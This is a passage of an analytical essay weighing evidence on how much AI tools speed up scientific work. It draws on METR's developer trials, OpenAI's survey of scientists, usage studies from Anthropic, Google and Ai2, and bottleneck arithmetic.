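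1. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. They paid $150 per hour.
2. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
3. A simulated coin flip decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Those who could mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.
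4. The developers did the work, recorded their screens, and reported how long each task took, including changes that reviewers asked for.
5. At the end, they estimated how much AI had changed their speed.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Before starting, they expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

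The developers went wrong in comparing work done with AI to work done without it. They reported their own hours, so the trial doesn't show that people can't tell how long a task took. But a developer who fixes a bug with AI in two hours has to guess how long it would have taken without AI. OpenAI's respondents had to make the same kind of guess, with less to go on. The developers had just done about 15 tasks each, some with AI allowed and some without, and they still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

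Enthusiasm doesn't fully explain the error either. Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result. Economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%, so both groups were further off than the developers who used the tools. The trial didn't compare enthusiastic developers with skeptical ones, so it didn't test the second half of Glynn's remark.

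To see what an error of this size would do to OpenAI's figures, the METR results can be put in the same form. A belief that AI saved 20% is a time ratio of 1.25, and the real ratio was 1/1.19, or 0.84. The developers overestimated the ratio by a factor of about 1.49. If OpenAI's respondents did the same, their answers shrink considerably:

| Activity | Estimated ratio | Ratio after dividing by 1.49 | Change in time |
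|---|---|---|---|
| Research software | 2.83 | 1.90 | 47% less |
| Ideation | about 2 | 1.34 | 26% less |
| Average of all eight | 1.9 | 1.28 | 22% less |
| Research management | 1.35 | 0.91 | 10% more |

This is only an illustration, since there is no reason to think that everyone errs by the same factor, or by the same factor in every activity. But it shows that if scientists' estimates were as far off as those METR found, they could still be saving time in most activities, though about half as much as they claim, and would be losing time in research management.

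### What METR found later

The tools in that trial are now old. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, and the data pointed to a modest speed-up this time. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the data were unreliable, for three reasons:

- More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They may be the people AI helps most, so losing them probably made the estimated speed-up too small.
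- METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 per hour, which changed who was willing to join.
- Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to say how much time they had spent on any one task.

METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, mostly because participants said so. Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR calling its own data only very weak evidence for how much more. METR was therefore again relying partly on developers' own reports to judge the size of the effect, though its first trial had given good reason to distrust them.

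The latest experiment avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all worked on speeding up the same script, which further trains an existing AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave each person eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

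METR's 1.8 is close to OpenAI's 1.9 only by coincidence, because METR compared one model with another, while OpenAI's respondents compared working with AI to working without it. Compared with no AI, the effect of Fable 5 is larger than 1.8 if Opus 4.6 already made people faster at this task, and smaller if it slowed them down. The pilot also covers only one task, with a clear score, which suits AI well. Still, it shows that the model can matter a great deal, so a slowdown measured with the tools of early 2025 is weak evidence about the speed of scientists who used much newer ones in the summer of 2026.

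### Do programmers' mistakes carry over to scientists?

The slowdown itself probably doesn't carry over, at least for software. METR's developers were especially hard for AI to help because they knew their projects intimately, the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and reviewers held every change to a high standard. Becker and colleagues warn that their result doesn't mean AI is useless elsewhere. They cite two earlier experiments on artificial coding tasks in which AI made people 21% and 56% faster. In one, programmers wrote a very basic web server.

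A lot of scientific programming looks more like the web server. An ecologist who needs a script to merge three spreadsheets doesn't have to fit it into a million lines of old code, and may have forgotten half the commands since the last time. A large saving on software is therefore plausible, but the ecologist is a poor judge of it. A professional programmer has some idea how long a script takes to write by hand, while someone who has written only four is guessing at both the time and the quality.

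Writing and analysis in a scientist's own field are closer to METR's setting, because the scientist is an expert with high standards. A crystallographer who has written 60 papers may write a decent methods section faster than they can tell ChatGPT what to put in it. METR's result is most likely to carry over to work like this, if it carries over at all.

The misjudgment is more likely than the slowdown to carry over to scientists. For scientists and programmers alike, waiting for an answer while half-reading email doesn't feel like work, and a draft that appears in seconds is more memorable than the hour of small corrections afterwards. But METR measured the misjudgment in 16 people whom AI slowed down. It may be smaller where AI helps a lot, since someone who finishes a week's work in an afternoon would almost certainly notice.

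The ranking of the activities is more trustworthy than the ratios. If scientists exaggerate their time savings to a similar degree for every activity, software still ranks well above research management. In comments reported by البيان, the metascience researcher Zhicheng Lin said that scientists still get relatively little out of AI for data and software. If Lin is right, software, which has the largest saving per task, is also an activity where scientists could use AI much more.

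### Do scientists who use AI write more papers?

Counting what scientists produce avoids relying on their self-assessment. Kusumegi and colleagues did this in *Science* in 2025, using their detector of AI-written abstracts. They treated an author's first flagged preprint as the start of that author's AI use, then compared the author's later output with that of scientists whose papers were not flagged. Adopters posted about a third more preprints in the collection that covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more in biology and in the social sciences.

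If the adopters worked the same hours as before, producing a third more papers means they spent 25% less time on each, and producing 50% more means 33% less. Both are well below the 47% in OpenAI's survey. The figures are compatible because a paper also requires fieldwork and waiting, which ChatGPT does little to shorten, and scientists may spend the hours they save on something other than papers.

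The method could exaggerate the effect. The detector can flag only posted preprints, so measured adoption will tend to coincide with a productive period. An author who posts ten preprints also has ten times as many chances to be flagged, correctly or by mistake, as an author who posts one. And scientists may start using AI because they have many results to write up, in which case they would have posted more papers anyway.

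The findings on quality are also a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's estimates. More complex writing went with a better chance of journal publication in papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance in papers with them. Polished prose used to be a rough sign of careful work, and with AI it no longer is. OpenAI's respondents had to compare work "at the same quality". A scientist who judges a draft by how well it reads could easily mistake a weaker paper for an equal one and report time savings that come partly from less thorough work.

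The threefold gap in output that Hao and colleagues found is much larger, and Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026) attributes it to AI in its headline. If AI caused the whole gap, the ratio would be 3 for entire papers, higher than respondents claimed even for software. This is another reason to think that much of the gap reflects who adopts AI.

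### What would measure the effect?

The most direct test would be to repeat METR's first trial with scientists. They would list tasks they already planned to do, such as writing a methods section or cleaning a dataset, and a coin flip would determine which ones they could use AI for. They would record their time, including time spent checking, and colleagues who didn't know which tasks had involved AI would rate the results. This would give a measured time ratio for each activity at equal quality. Recruiting would be the hard part because many of the scientists who rely most on AI would refuse to give it up for half their tasks, as METR's developers did.

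A different test would compare the later preprints, code and datasets of lottery winners and losers, whom OpenAI has already separated at random. Anyone with both lists could do this without reading any messages, because those outputs are public.

Neither Liao and colleagues' abstract nor OpenAI's November announcement mentions such a comparison.

There would be enough applicants for a useful comparison. An application could cover up to five people, so 10,000 seats means at least 2,000 successful applicants out of more than 13,000, and up to about 11,000 unsuccessful ones. If applicants post an average of 0.75 preprints each in three months, with a standard deviation of 1, a comparison of this size would usually detect a difference of about 9%, which is much smaller than the gap Kusumegi and colleagues found.

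But the lottery determined who got a free seat, and losers could still pay for ChatGPT or use a competitor. Suppose 90% of winners and 60% of losers use AI heavily, and heavy use raises output by 20%. Winners would then produce only about 5% more than losers, a difference too small to detect reliably. Researchers could correct for this by surveying both groups about their use and scaling up the difference in output, but that would also scale up the noise. The lottery is therefore better suited to measuring the effect of free access than the effect of using AI.

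The comparison may also have been too short for some fields. Winners got their seats around late August, and in November OpenAI told researchers on the waitlist that those who qualified would get instructions for activating accounts before the new round opened on the 23rd. If most of the losers qualified, the clean comparison lasted about three months. That is long enough to see a difference in code and perhaps in mathematics preprints, but a biologist who got access in August will usually still be working on the same experiments in November. Differences in later papers could reflect only the three-month head start and the winners' more generous subscription.

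The new round can't serve as the lottery, because OpenAI gives out seats in the order people apply. Those who apply in the first hour are probably keener on AI than those who apply a week later and find the seats gone, so a difference in output between the two groups would again be hard to attribute to ChatGPT.

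## Do scientists expect faster discoveries, and would faster tasks produce them?

Nearly all survey respondents expect AI to bring discoveries sooner. Faster tasks alone would do that only if those tasks take up much of a project's time. Most respondents expect a larger gain than their reported time savings would easily produce.

### The ten-year question

The survey's question was how long an important discovery that would take ten years without AI would take with it. EconoTimes and 智东西 each report part of the results, which fit together like this:

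| Time with AI | Years gained | Implied speed | Share of 250 answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or less | 7 or more | At least 3.3 times | 21.6% | 54 |
| 4 to 7 years | 3 to 6 | 1.4 to 2.5 times | 50.4% | 126 |
| Over 7 but under 10 years | Under 3 | Up to 1.4 times | 25.6% | 64 |
| 10 years or more | None | No faster | 2.4% | 6 |

The headline figure of 98% is the sum of the top three rows, so a geneticist who expects the discovery after nine and a half years counts as much as one who expects it after two. The share who expect to gain at least three years, 72%, is a better measure of optimism.

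The question was also about one imagined discovery, whereas Liao and colleagues write in their abstract that respondents expect AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. An astronomer might picture a discovery hidden in old telescope data, where AI can help a lot, but expect little change in the rest of astronomy.

Some respondents may also have been thinking of today's AI and others of future AI. A discovery ten years away in 2026 would arrive in 2036, and the tools will probably improve a great deal before then. Someone who finds today's ChatGPT only slightly useful could reasonably answer "five years" if they expect that improvement.

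Sampling error on the 98% is small. If the 250 people surveyed were a random sample of a larger group, the true figure for that group would probably lie between 95% and 99%. Surveying 10,000 people recruited in the same way would narrow that range but would not reduce the selection effect.

### Are mathematicians more optimistic than engineers?

智东西 reports that 31% of respondents in mathematics and statistics expected the discovery within three years, compared with 28% in computer science and 10% in engineering. It doesn't give the group sizes. The percentages show only that at least 13 people answered in mathematics and statistics, because no smaller group can produce 31% after rounding.

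If the seven groups were equal, with about 36 people each, the three figures would represent about 11 people in mathematics, 10 in computer science and 4 in engineering. The one-person difference between mathematics and computer science would be meaningless. The seven-person difference between mathematics and engineering is more suggestive, but with seven groups this small, a gap that wide between some two of them can easily arise by chance.

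The engineers may also be less pessimistic than they look, because these percentages cover only the most optimistic answers. An engineer who answered "four years" still expects research to go 2.5 times as fast.

### Why respondents expect a gain

Of the 367 reasons respondents gave, just over half were about faster tasks, 23% were about finding more promising research questions, and 14% were about exploring a wider range of questions.

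Better questions can lead to an earlier discovery without speeding up any task. Suppose a chemistry group is looking for a better battery electrolyte and spends two years on each family of materials. If the fifth family works, the discovery takes ten years. If AI helps the group try that family third, the discovery takes six years, even though each measurement takes as long as before.

The effect of studying a wider range of questions is harder to express in years. The group might find something useful that nobody was looking for, but it would have less time for the electrolyte. More questions also require more tests, and the scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed already report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

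### How much faster does a whole project become?

If the steps of a project follow one another, a simple formula gives the answer. Computer scientists know it as Amdahl's law. When AI makes a share p of the work r times as fast, and the rest takes as long as ever:

speed of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/r)

Suppose coding takes up 20% of a project and becomes 2.83 times as fast, which is the respondents' average estimate for research software. Coding then takes 7% of the project's original length. The other 80% stays the same, so the project takes 87% as long and is only 1.15 times as fast. A discovery that would have taken ten years would take 8.7 years, or eight years if coding took no time at all.

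The same calculation for other shares, again starting from ten years:

| Share of the project that AI speeds up | 1.9 times as fast | 2.83 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.1 years | 8.7 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 7.6 years | 6.8 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 6.2 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |
| 100% | 5.3 years | 3.5 years | 0 years |

At the survey's average speedup of 1.9 times, AI would have to speed up about 63% of a ten-year project to save three years. That is a large share for a scientist who spends most of the week at the bench. If the 1.9 applies only to the hours spent with AI, and the whole week's work goes about 1.2 times as fast, the project would take 8.2 years, and 72% of respondents expect a larger gain than that.

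The 54 people who answered "three years or less" expect an even larger speedup. If every part of their research sped up as much as software work does in the average estimate, the discovery would still take 3.5 years. They may save an unusually large amount of time themselves, but they are probably also counting on better AI or better questions.

The formula can overestimate the time saved. If a plant biologist writes code while seedlings grow, faster coding saves no time because the biologist still has to wait for the seedlings. The formula can also underestimate the time saved, because a quick analysis may reveal in the second month that an experiment is failing, when the biologist might otherwise have continued it until the sixth.

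OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents help the company's own researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments, but that overall progress probably won't keep up with those measures because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. These researchers work mostly on computers and have better access to AI than almost anyone, so a soil scientist should expect a wider gap between faster tasks and faster discoveries.

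### What limits the respondents' research

Among respondents, 51.8% cited limited time or staffing as a constraint on their research, 43.8% cited limited funding, and 25.5% cited difficulty validating or reproducing results. The figures don't show which constraint matters most to each person.

Faster tasks help most directly with the first constraint, "time or staffing", but that category covers different shortages. A theorist who lacks time for calculations could gain a lot from ChatGPT, while a marine laboratory that needs another diver would gain very little.

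The other 48.2%, or 121 people, didn't choose time or staffing, although they could name three constraints. At least 114 of them still expected AI to bring the discovery sooner, since only six people expected no gain and one skipped the question. They may think AI helps in some other way, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

Money is harder for AI to replace. If a chemist can afford 40 runs a year on a shared instrument, quicker analysis doesn't provide the money for a 41st. AI could help the chemist choose 40 better runs, the kind of gain described in the 23% of reasons that concerned promising questions. It could also help the chemist write a stronger grant application, but the funder would have no more money to hand out if every applicant did the same.

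Validation may even get harder. A group that produces twice as many candidate results but has the same equipment for testing them will test a smaller share. 智东西 similarly concludes from the study that staff, money and equipment will determine how many of the new ideas anyone can test. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's report mentions that science may need broader investment.

### Would scientists use the time to do better work?

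Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, argue that scientists who save time will mostly start the next project sooner rather than make each paper more thorough. They use a mathematical model adapted from theories of how animals forage. A bird leaves a bush when the remaining berries are so sparse that it would do better, on average, by flying to another. In the model, a scientist likewise leaves a paper when they would do better, on average, by starting another.

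Each project goes through these stages:

1. In the discovery phase, the scientist develops a hypothesis, runs experiments and looks at early data. Only then does the scientist learn how valuable the project is.
2. The scientist abandons the project or develops it.
3. A project worth developing needs some required work before anyone can publish it, such as figures, typesetting and submission forms.
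4. The scientist can then refine it further, for example with follow-up experiments or deeper statistics. Each extra week adds less than the one before.

The scientist chooses what to develop, and for how long, to get the most benefit per unit of time over many projects. The scientist does best to stop refining a paper when another week on it would add less than an average week of research. AI that speeds up work makes the average week more productive, so that point usually comes earlier.

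The effect on the choice of projects depends on which stage AI speeds up:

| What AI speeds up | Which projects scientists develop | How thoroughly |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery phase | Only the more valuable ones | Less |
| Required work | Less valuable ones as well | Less |
| Further refinement | Could go either way | More |

An invented example shows the size of these effects. It assumes that all projects are equally valuable, that discovery and required work together take nine months, and that b months of refinement capture b/(b + 1) of a project's possible value. In the last column, 1 is the value of one fully developed project.

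| | Discovery and required work | Best time for refinement | Value captured per paper | Papers per year | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 9 months | 3 months | 75% | 1 | 0.75 |
| AI speeds up discovery and required work | 4 months | 2 months | 67% | 2 | 1.33 |
| AI makes refinement four times as fast | 9 months | 1.5 months | 86% | 1.14 | 0.98 |

In the second row, the scientist publishes twice as many papers but each is less complete, which Duede and colleagues call doing "more, less well". The total value per year still rises by 78%, so the model gives no reason to think AI would slow discovery. AI may even help with rare, important discoveries, since scientists get through more projects and still develop the most valuable ones most thoroughly.

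The incentive to cut corners is also weak in this example. A scientist who kept refining for three months after getting AI would lose only about 4% of the possible value per year. Pressure from a strict journal or a demanding supervisor could easily outweigh that loss. The incentive could be stronger with other numbers, and the model has no data to show how strong it actually is.

OpenAI's categories only partly match the model's stages. Reading and ideation belong mostly to the discovery phase, but writing includes both required work and polishing prose, which Duede and colleagues count as refinement. The model predicts more papers on weaker projects if scientists mainly use ChatGPT to format references and draft cover letters, but more thorough papers if they mainly use it to run extra analyses.

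Duede and colleagues make the generous assumption that AI adds no errors, because they want to show that even a well-functioning tool would have side effects. They also treat time as the only limited resource, which may be wrong for the 43.8% of respondents who named funding. If the next project can't start until a grant arrives in March, the scientist loses little by spending January and February on improving the current paper.

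Their prediction fits Kusumegi and colleagues' finding that scientists posted more preprints after adopting AI. But the finding would also fit if AI only made writing easier and thoroughness stayed the same. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing how complete the papers are, for instance by counting robustness checks.

### Could AI remove the bottlenecks itself?

All the bottleneck arithmetic above assumes that slow steps stay slow. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) quotes Mihai Codreanu, who co-led Google's study, as saying that the limits on discovery still come from kinds of tasks that AI may not yet do well. If AI learns to do those tasks, the limits will move. Anthropic's own study of researchers includes scenarios for such acceleration.

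Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that AI can automate biology laboratories and shorten experiments from months to days. It also notes that a new drug in the United States often takes 12 to 15 years to get from research to approval. If laboratory experiments took up five of 15 years and became 30 times as fast, the drug would arrive after about ten years, which is a large gain. But most of the remaining time might go to clinical trials, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years.

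Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a shift in 2025 from using AI to improve individual steps towards using it to replace entire scientific workflows, with weather prediction as one example. Weather suits this unusually well because researchers can check a forecast against the weather that follows, without building an experiment.

The strongest examples come from mathematics and theoretical computer science. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved the Exponential Time Hypothesis false in October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of assigning "true" or "false" to many variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. If the hypothesis were true, the time needed to solve the hardest cases would have to grow exponentially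 with the number of variables. Many other results in computer science assumed it was true.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) describes a separate refutation, for which a Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. The model did the part that had held up researchers for about 25 years, which is very different from making 20% of a project 2.83 times as fast.

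This result came out less than two weeks before the date on OpenAI's paper, so most or all respondents had presumably already answered the survey. A survey today might find even more optimism, at least among mathematicians and computer scientists.

One proof is still weak evidence about the average discovery. Companies announce the problems their models solve but rarely list failed attempts, and nobody knows how long people would have needed to refute the hypothesis by themselves. The proof is also weak evidence about ordinary work in the program, where requests for a whole research project made up 0.4% of messages.

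### Why a laboratory is different

A proof contains everything needed to check it. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. So AI can sharply reduce the work needed to validate results in mathematics. It can also try thousands of approaches and discard the failures, using only computing time.

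A biologist has to check a claim about a living cell by growing cells and experimenting on them, because examining the argument for it isn't enough. If the experiment fails, the hypothesis may be wrong or a reagent may have been contaminated, and repeating the experiment takes more weeks and money. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has helped less in the laboratory than in other parts of research, as these differences would suggest.

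Robots can run more experiments at once, but they can't make every experiment shorter. A wheat breeder who gets 1,000 promising genetic changes from an AI model in an afternoon still has to wait a growing season to see how the plants cope with drought. With only 50 plots, the breeder would need 20 seasons to test all 1,000. The breeder would save most of that time if the model could reliably pick the best 50, but checking that would take at least one season in the field.

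## Do studies from other sources find the same?

Other studies mostly find the same. Scientists in them also use AI a lot for writing, say it saves them time, and spend part of that time checking its output. The studies differ most clearly on the most common use, which is reading in OpenAI's study but data analysis in a similar study of Anthropic's assistant Claude, and apparently also in Google's study of Gemini.

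### Google: hours saved and hours spent checking

Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT FutureTech and several universities, released their study in September 2026. Besides the 15 million Gemini interactions, they used a survey of scientists and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized AI models, built for purposes such as predicting protein structures or the weather. They classified all three using the same list of scientific tasks. The surveyed scientists used specialized models about as much as coding assistants.

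The 637 survey participants came from online panels, according to Hall. They didn't have to apply for an AI product to take part, so they are probably more typical than OpenAI's 251 respondents, though Hall warns that frequent AI users may be overrepresented here too. Of the 637, 46.6% said they used AI tools intensively in their research, and 7.2% said they used them rarely or never.

On average, they reported saving just under seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A quarter of seven hours is an hour and 45 minutes, so if their estimates didn't already subtract checking time, nearly half of the people with typical savings would gain less than five and a quarter hours. These figures are self-reported, but they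 give a rough estimate of how much time goes to checking, the difficulty that OpenAI's respondents named most often.

About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. AI is a plausible cause, because it makes hypotheses easier to generate. But a backlog can also grow because a laboratory loses a technician, and most of the scientists didn't report a growing backlog.

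The biomedical data scientist James Zou, who builds automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that real laboratories can so far automate only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

### Anthropic: 207,049 research sessions

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) came out on 5 November, one day before the date on OpenAI's paper. It covers sessions from 2 August to 30 September, which includes all 34 days OpenAI studied, so the time of year can't explain much of the difference between the two papers.

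박정환 (2026), in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a summary for Korean machine-learning developers, describes how Anthropic analyzed research sessions. One classifier identified scientific research sessions on personal accounts. Another assigned each session to a field and task in SciNet, a catalogue of 7,262 research tasks in 34 fields that its creators built with a language model. The sample contains 128,914 sessions from Claude's general interfaces and 78,135 from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

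Anthropic didn't verify who was a scientist, so a retired engineer discussing a theory of gravity could count as a physicist if the conversation looked enough like research.

But Anthropic did test its labels on 5,000 synthetic transcripts with known answers. The classifier got the field right 83% of the time and the exact task 69% of the time. Excluding transcripts that still contained the label's wording lowered task accuracy to 64%. Accuracy may be lower on real conversations, which are messier. Results for broad categories are more reliable, because a session about plotting data still counts as data analysis if the classifier mislabels it as a statistical test.

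Fields with more researchers generally had more sessions, but some used Claude far more than others of their size. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers, but their field accounted for 11.9% of Claude sessions and 32.7% of Claude Code sessions. Specialists in AI and machine learning make up 1.2% of researchers but accounted for 15.2% of Claude Code sessions. Chemistry and medicine had few sessions for their size, presumably because chemists spend much of their time in the laboratory and physicians with patients.

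By task, the sessions compare with researchers' estimated time as follows:

| Task category | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideation and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The time shares come from SciNet and leave out teaching, peer review and other duties that take up an estimated 63.4% of researchers' time. Drafting manuscripts was the most common single task in both products.

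OpenAI's finding that 68% of scientists used ChatGPT for ideation is compatible with the much lower 4.2% in Anthropic's study, because the first figure counts people and the second counts sessions. If sessions about ideas are spread at random, someone with 20 research sessions has a 58% chance of at least one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) gives Anthropic's possible explanations for the low share: scientists may discuss ideas during sessions that get another label, prefer to develop ideas themselves, or think current AI isn't good at it.

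### Use is highest where Claude already does well

Anthropic also found that scientists use Claude most for tasks that suit AI, and less for those they consider most important. It had a language model compare research tasks in pairs and pick the one AI could do better, then ranked the tasks by their wins and losses. Tasks in the top fifth, such as plotting data, appeared in Claude sessions about twice as often as their share of research time would suggest, and in Claude Code sessions four times as often. Scientists hardly used Claude for tasks in the bottom fifth, such as purifying mixtures.

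Much of this is unsurprising, since a chatbot can't do physical tasks, which therefore get both a low rating and little use. *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the ratings also correlate at 0.78 with how well a task suits reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error with feedback. A statistical calculation suits this method better than an interpretation of a poem because a program can score the calculation more easily.

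The ratings are still one AI model's estimates of what AI can do, not test results. If the model has learned from the internet that people use chatbots for plots, it may rate plots highly for that reason. The ratings would then correlate with use partly because they already reflected it.

Another weakness of the comparison with importance is that the survey and the sessions covered different mixes of fields. Anthropic surveyed 528 scientists, mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences, who ranked ideation first and data gathering second in importance for research results. Computer science had the largest share of sessions, and biologists may value data gathering more than machine-learning researchers do. Scientists could also have good reasons to do the most important work themselves, so low use doesn't show that they wanted help and couldn't get it.

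The results for a third product, Claude Science, are rather different. Ideation made up 8% of its sessions, slightly more than ideation's share of research time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in biology and biomedicine, Claude was highly autonomous in 73.3% of Claude Science sessions, compared with 23.7% in ordinary Claude. This is compatible with the finding that 0.4% of ChatGPT messages asked for autonomous research, because an agent can carry out one analysis by itself without running the whole project.

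### Two times or sixteen times as much research?

Anthropic also modeled how much more research the same budget could produce with AI. 新智元 gives results for three scenarios:

| Scenario | Computing and statistics | Laboratory sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Today's AI, widely adopted | About 2 times | 1.41 times in chemistry |
| AI automates 75% of non-physical work | About 7 to 8 times | 2 to 3 times |
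| AI automates all non-physical work | 15 to 16 times | 3 to 4 times |

In the first scenario, AI takes over 27% to 52% of research hours, depending on the field, with a median of 38%. Anthropic assumed that a researcher costs $95 an hour and an AI agent $30. It also assumed that the agent needs 12 minutes to replace an hour of human work, so each hour replaced costs $6 instead of $95.

A simple calculation comes close to the results of this scenario. If AI takes over a share s of the hours, the same budget pays for this many times as much research:

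95 / ((1 − s) × 95 + s × 6)

When s is 52%, the formula gives 1.95, close to the 1.96 for computer science and 2.02 for statistics. When s is 27%, it gives 1.34, close to the 1.35 for the arts, the lowest field. When s is 100%, it gives 15.8, which explains the ceiling of "16 times". That ceiling is the price of an hour of human work divided by the price of the AI that replaces it, so it would double if the price of the AI halved.

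The formula fits the later scenarios less well. Physical work takes up about 40% of hours in the laboratory sciences, so automating the other 60% should give a factor of 2.3, not 3 to 4. Anthropic's model must include another effect, perhaps that AI helps a little with physical work or that scientists shift to projects that need less of it.

The assumption about money is also optimistic. When Claude does 38% of a professor's work, the university still pays the full salary, so the gain appears only if the professor starts more projects and has the equipment for them. According to Radar Digital, the simulations don't fully account for spending on equipment and materials or for the quality of the hypotheses. Anthropic presents the results as scenarios, not forecasts.

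### What happened when Anthropic gave researchers a coding agent

Anthropic has also run a randomized experiment, which OpenAI's study lacks. For *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers recruited researchers who hadn't adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code, starting in March 2026. Over six months, those 400 started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but didn't submit or post more papers.

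This is much less than the scenarios suggest, but it isn't a fair test of them. Six months is a short time in the social sciences, where a paper can easily take two years. The control group could also use AI, and many did:

| Used AI for | Given Claude Code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% |

Free access raised the share of people using AI for analysis by only seven percentage points. If all the extra projects came from people who used AI only because of the offer, the effect on those people would be much larger than 14%.

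More projects without more papers could mean that the papers haven't come out yet, or that researchers now start work they won't finish. The second explanation would fit the backlog in Google's survey. Another follow-up after a year or two should help show which is right.

The trial also shows why comparing users with non-users can be misleading. Researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents produced more research than those who hadn't, but those given access at random published no more than the control group. At least part of the adopters' lead probably comes from existing differences between the researchers who chose agents and those who didn't.

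### Evidence from outside the three companies

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, published data that outsiders can read. Its *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026) presents 258,935 queries from February to August 2025, shared with the consent of people using two literature tools. PaperFinder returns a list of papers, and ScholarQA writes a report with citations.

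The queries averaged 17 words in PaperFinder and 37 in ScholarQA, compared with about five in Ai2's ordinary search engine. Some users pasted in sections of unfinished manuscripts and asked for citations. Others described a half-remembered paper and asked for its title. A few asked for text that would get past plagiarism detectors.

Ai2's data can't show whether reading is more common than coding, because both tools are for working with scientific literature. But the data include requests that involve both reading and writing, such as those for citations to put in a manuscript.

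Ai2 also found that more than half of ScholarQA's users went back to an earlier report, sometimes days later. Reopening an old answer appears in OpenAI's data only if the scientist then sends another message, so the follow-up rate would not count scientists who only reread.

Yang (2026), in *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, drew a sample from public records of scientists rather than from an AI company's users. The sample was scientists whose profile on GitHub, a site for sharing code, is linked to ORCID, a registry of researchers. About 2.1% of them used Claude Code in February 2026, and Yang projected that about 10% would by the end of the year. Early-career and senior scientists adopted it more often than those in between, which Yang thinks may reflect caution among people still seeking tenure.

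In Anthropic's survey, by contrast, 20% of quantitative social scientists regularly used coding agents in March 2026, and 40% in October. The gap between 2.1% and 20% is due more to differences in measurement than to the month between the two figures. Yang counted users of one product among scientists in all fields, and probably could detect its use only in public code, whereas Anthropic asked people in a field with high adoption about every coding agent they used.

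Surveys by academics and publishers cover narrower questions. O'Brien and colleagues focused on programming, and their survey also included researchers who don't use AI. In the survey that Margolis cites, 70% of academics said they used AI for writing papers. This fits with writing being a prominent use in OpenAI's data, but it doesn't show how writing compares with reading or analysis.

Bianchini and Coroama studied the contribution statements of 117,211 papers published in *PLOS ONE* from 2018 to 2025, without asking about AI. After ChatGPT's release, fewer co-authors took part in each kind of work than expected from the earlier trend, especially in developing ideas, carrying out experiments and writing. The changes were largest in teams whose members had never worked together before.

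The drop in the number of people writing each paper would make sense if ChatGPT helps with drafts. But the drop in people carrying out experiments is hard to attribute to a chatbot, which makes another cause more likely, such as changes in funding or in the kinds of paper *PLOS ONE* receives. The study doesn't record which teams used AI, so it can't separate these explanations.

### The studies compared

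| | Liao and colleagues (OpenAI) | Codreanu and colleagues (Google) | Anthropic | Ai2 | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 1,819 program members, 251 survey respondents | Gemini users, 637 survey participants | Claude users on personal plans, 528 survey participants | Users of two literature tools who agreed to share data | Researchers who program, nearly all in the US |
| How the study identified scientists | Verified before access | Filter by occupation, then a classifier | Classifier applied to sessions | Use of a research tool | Survey |
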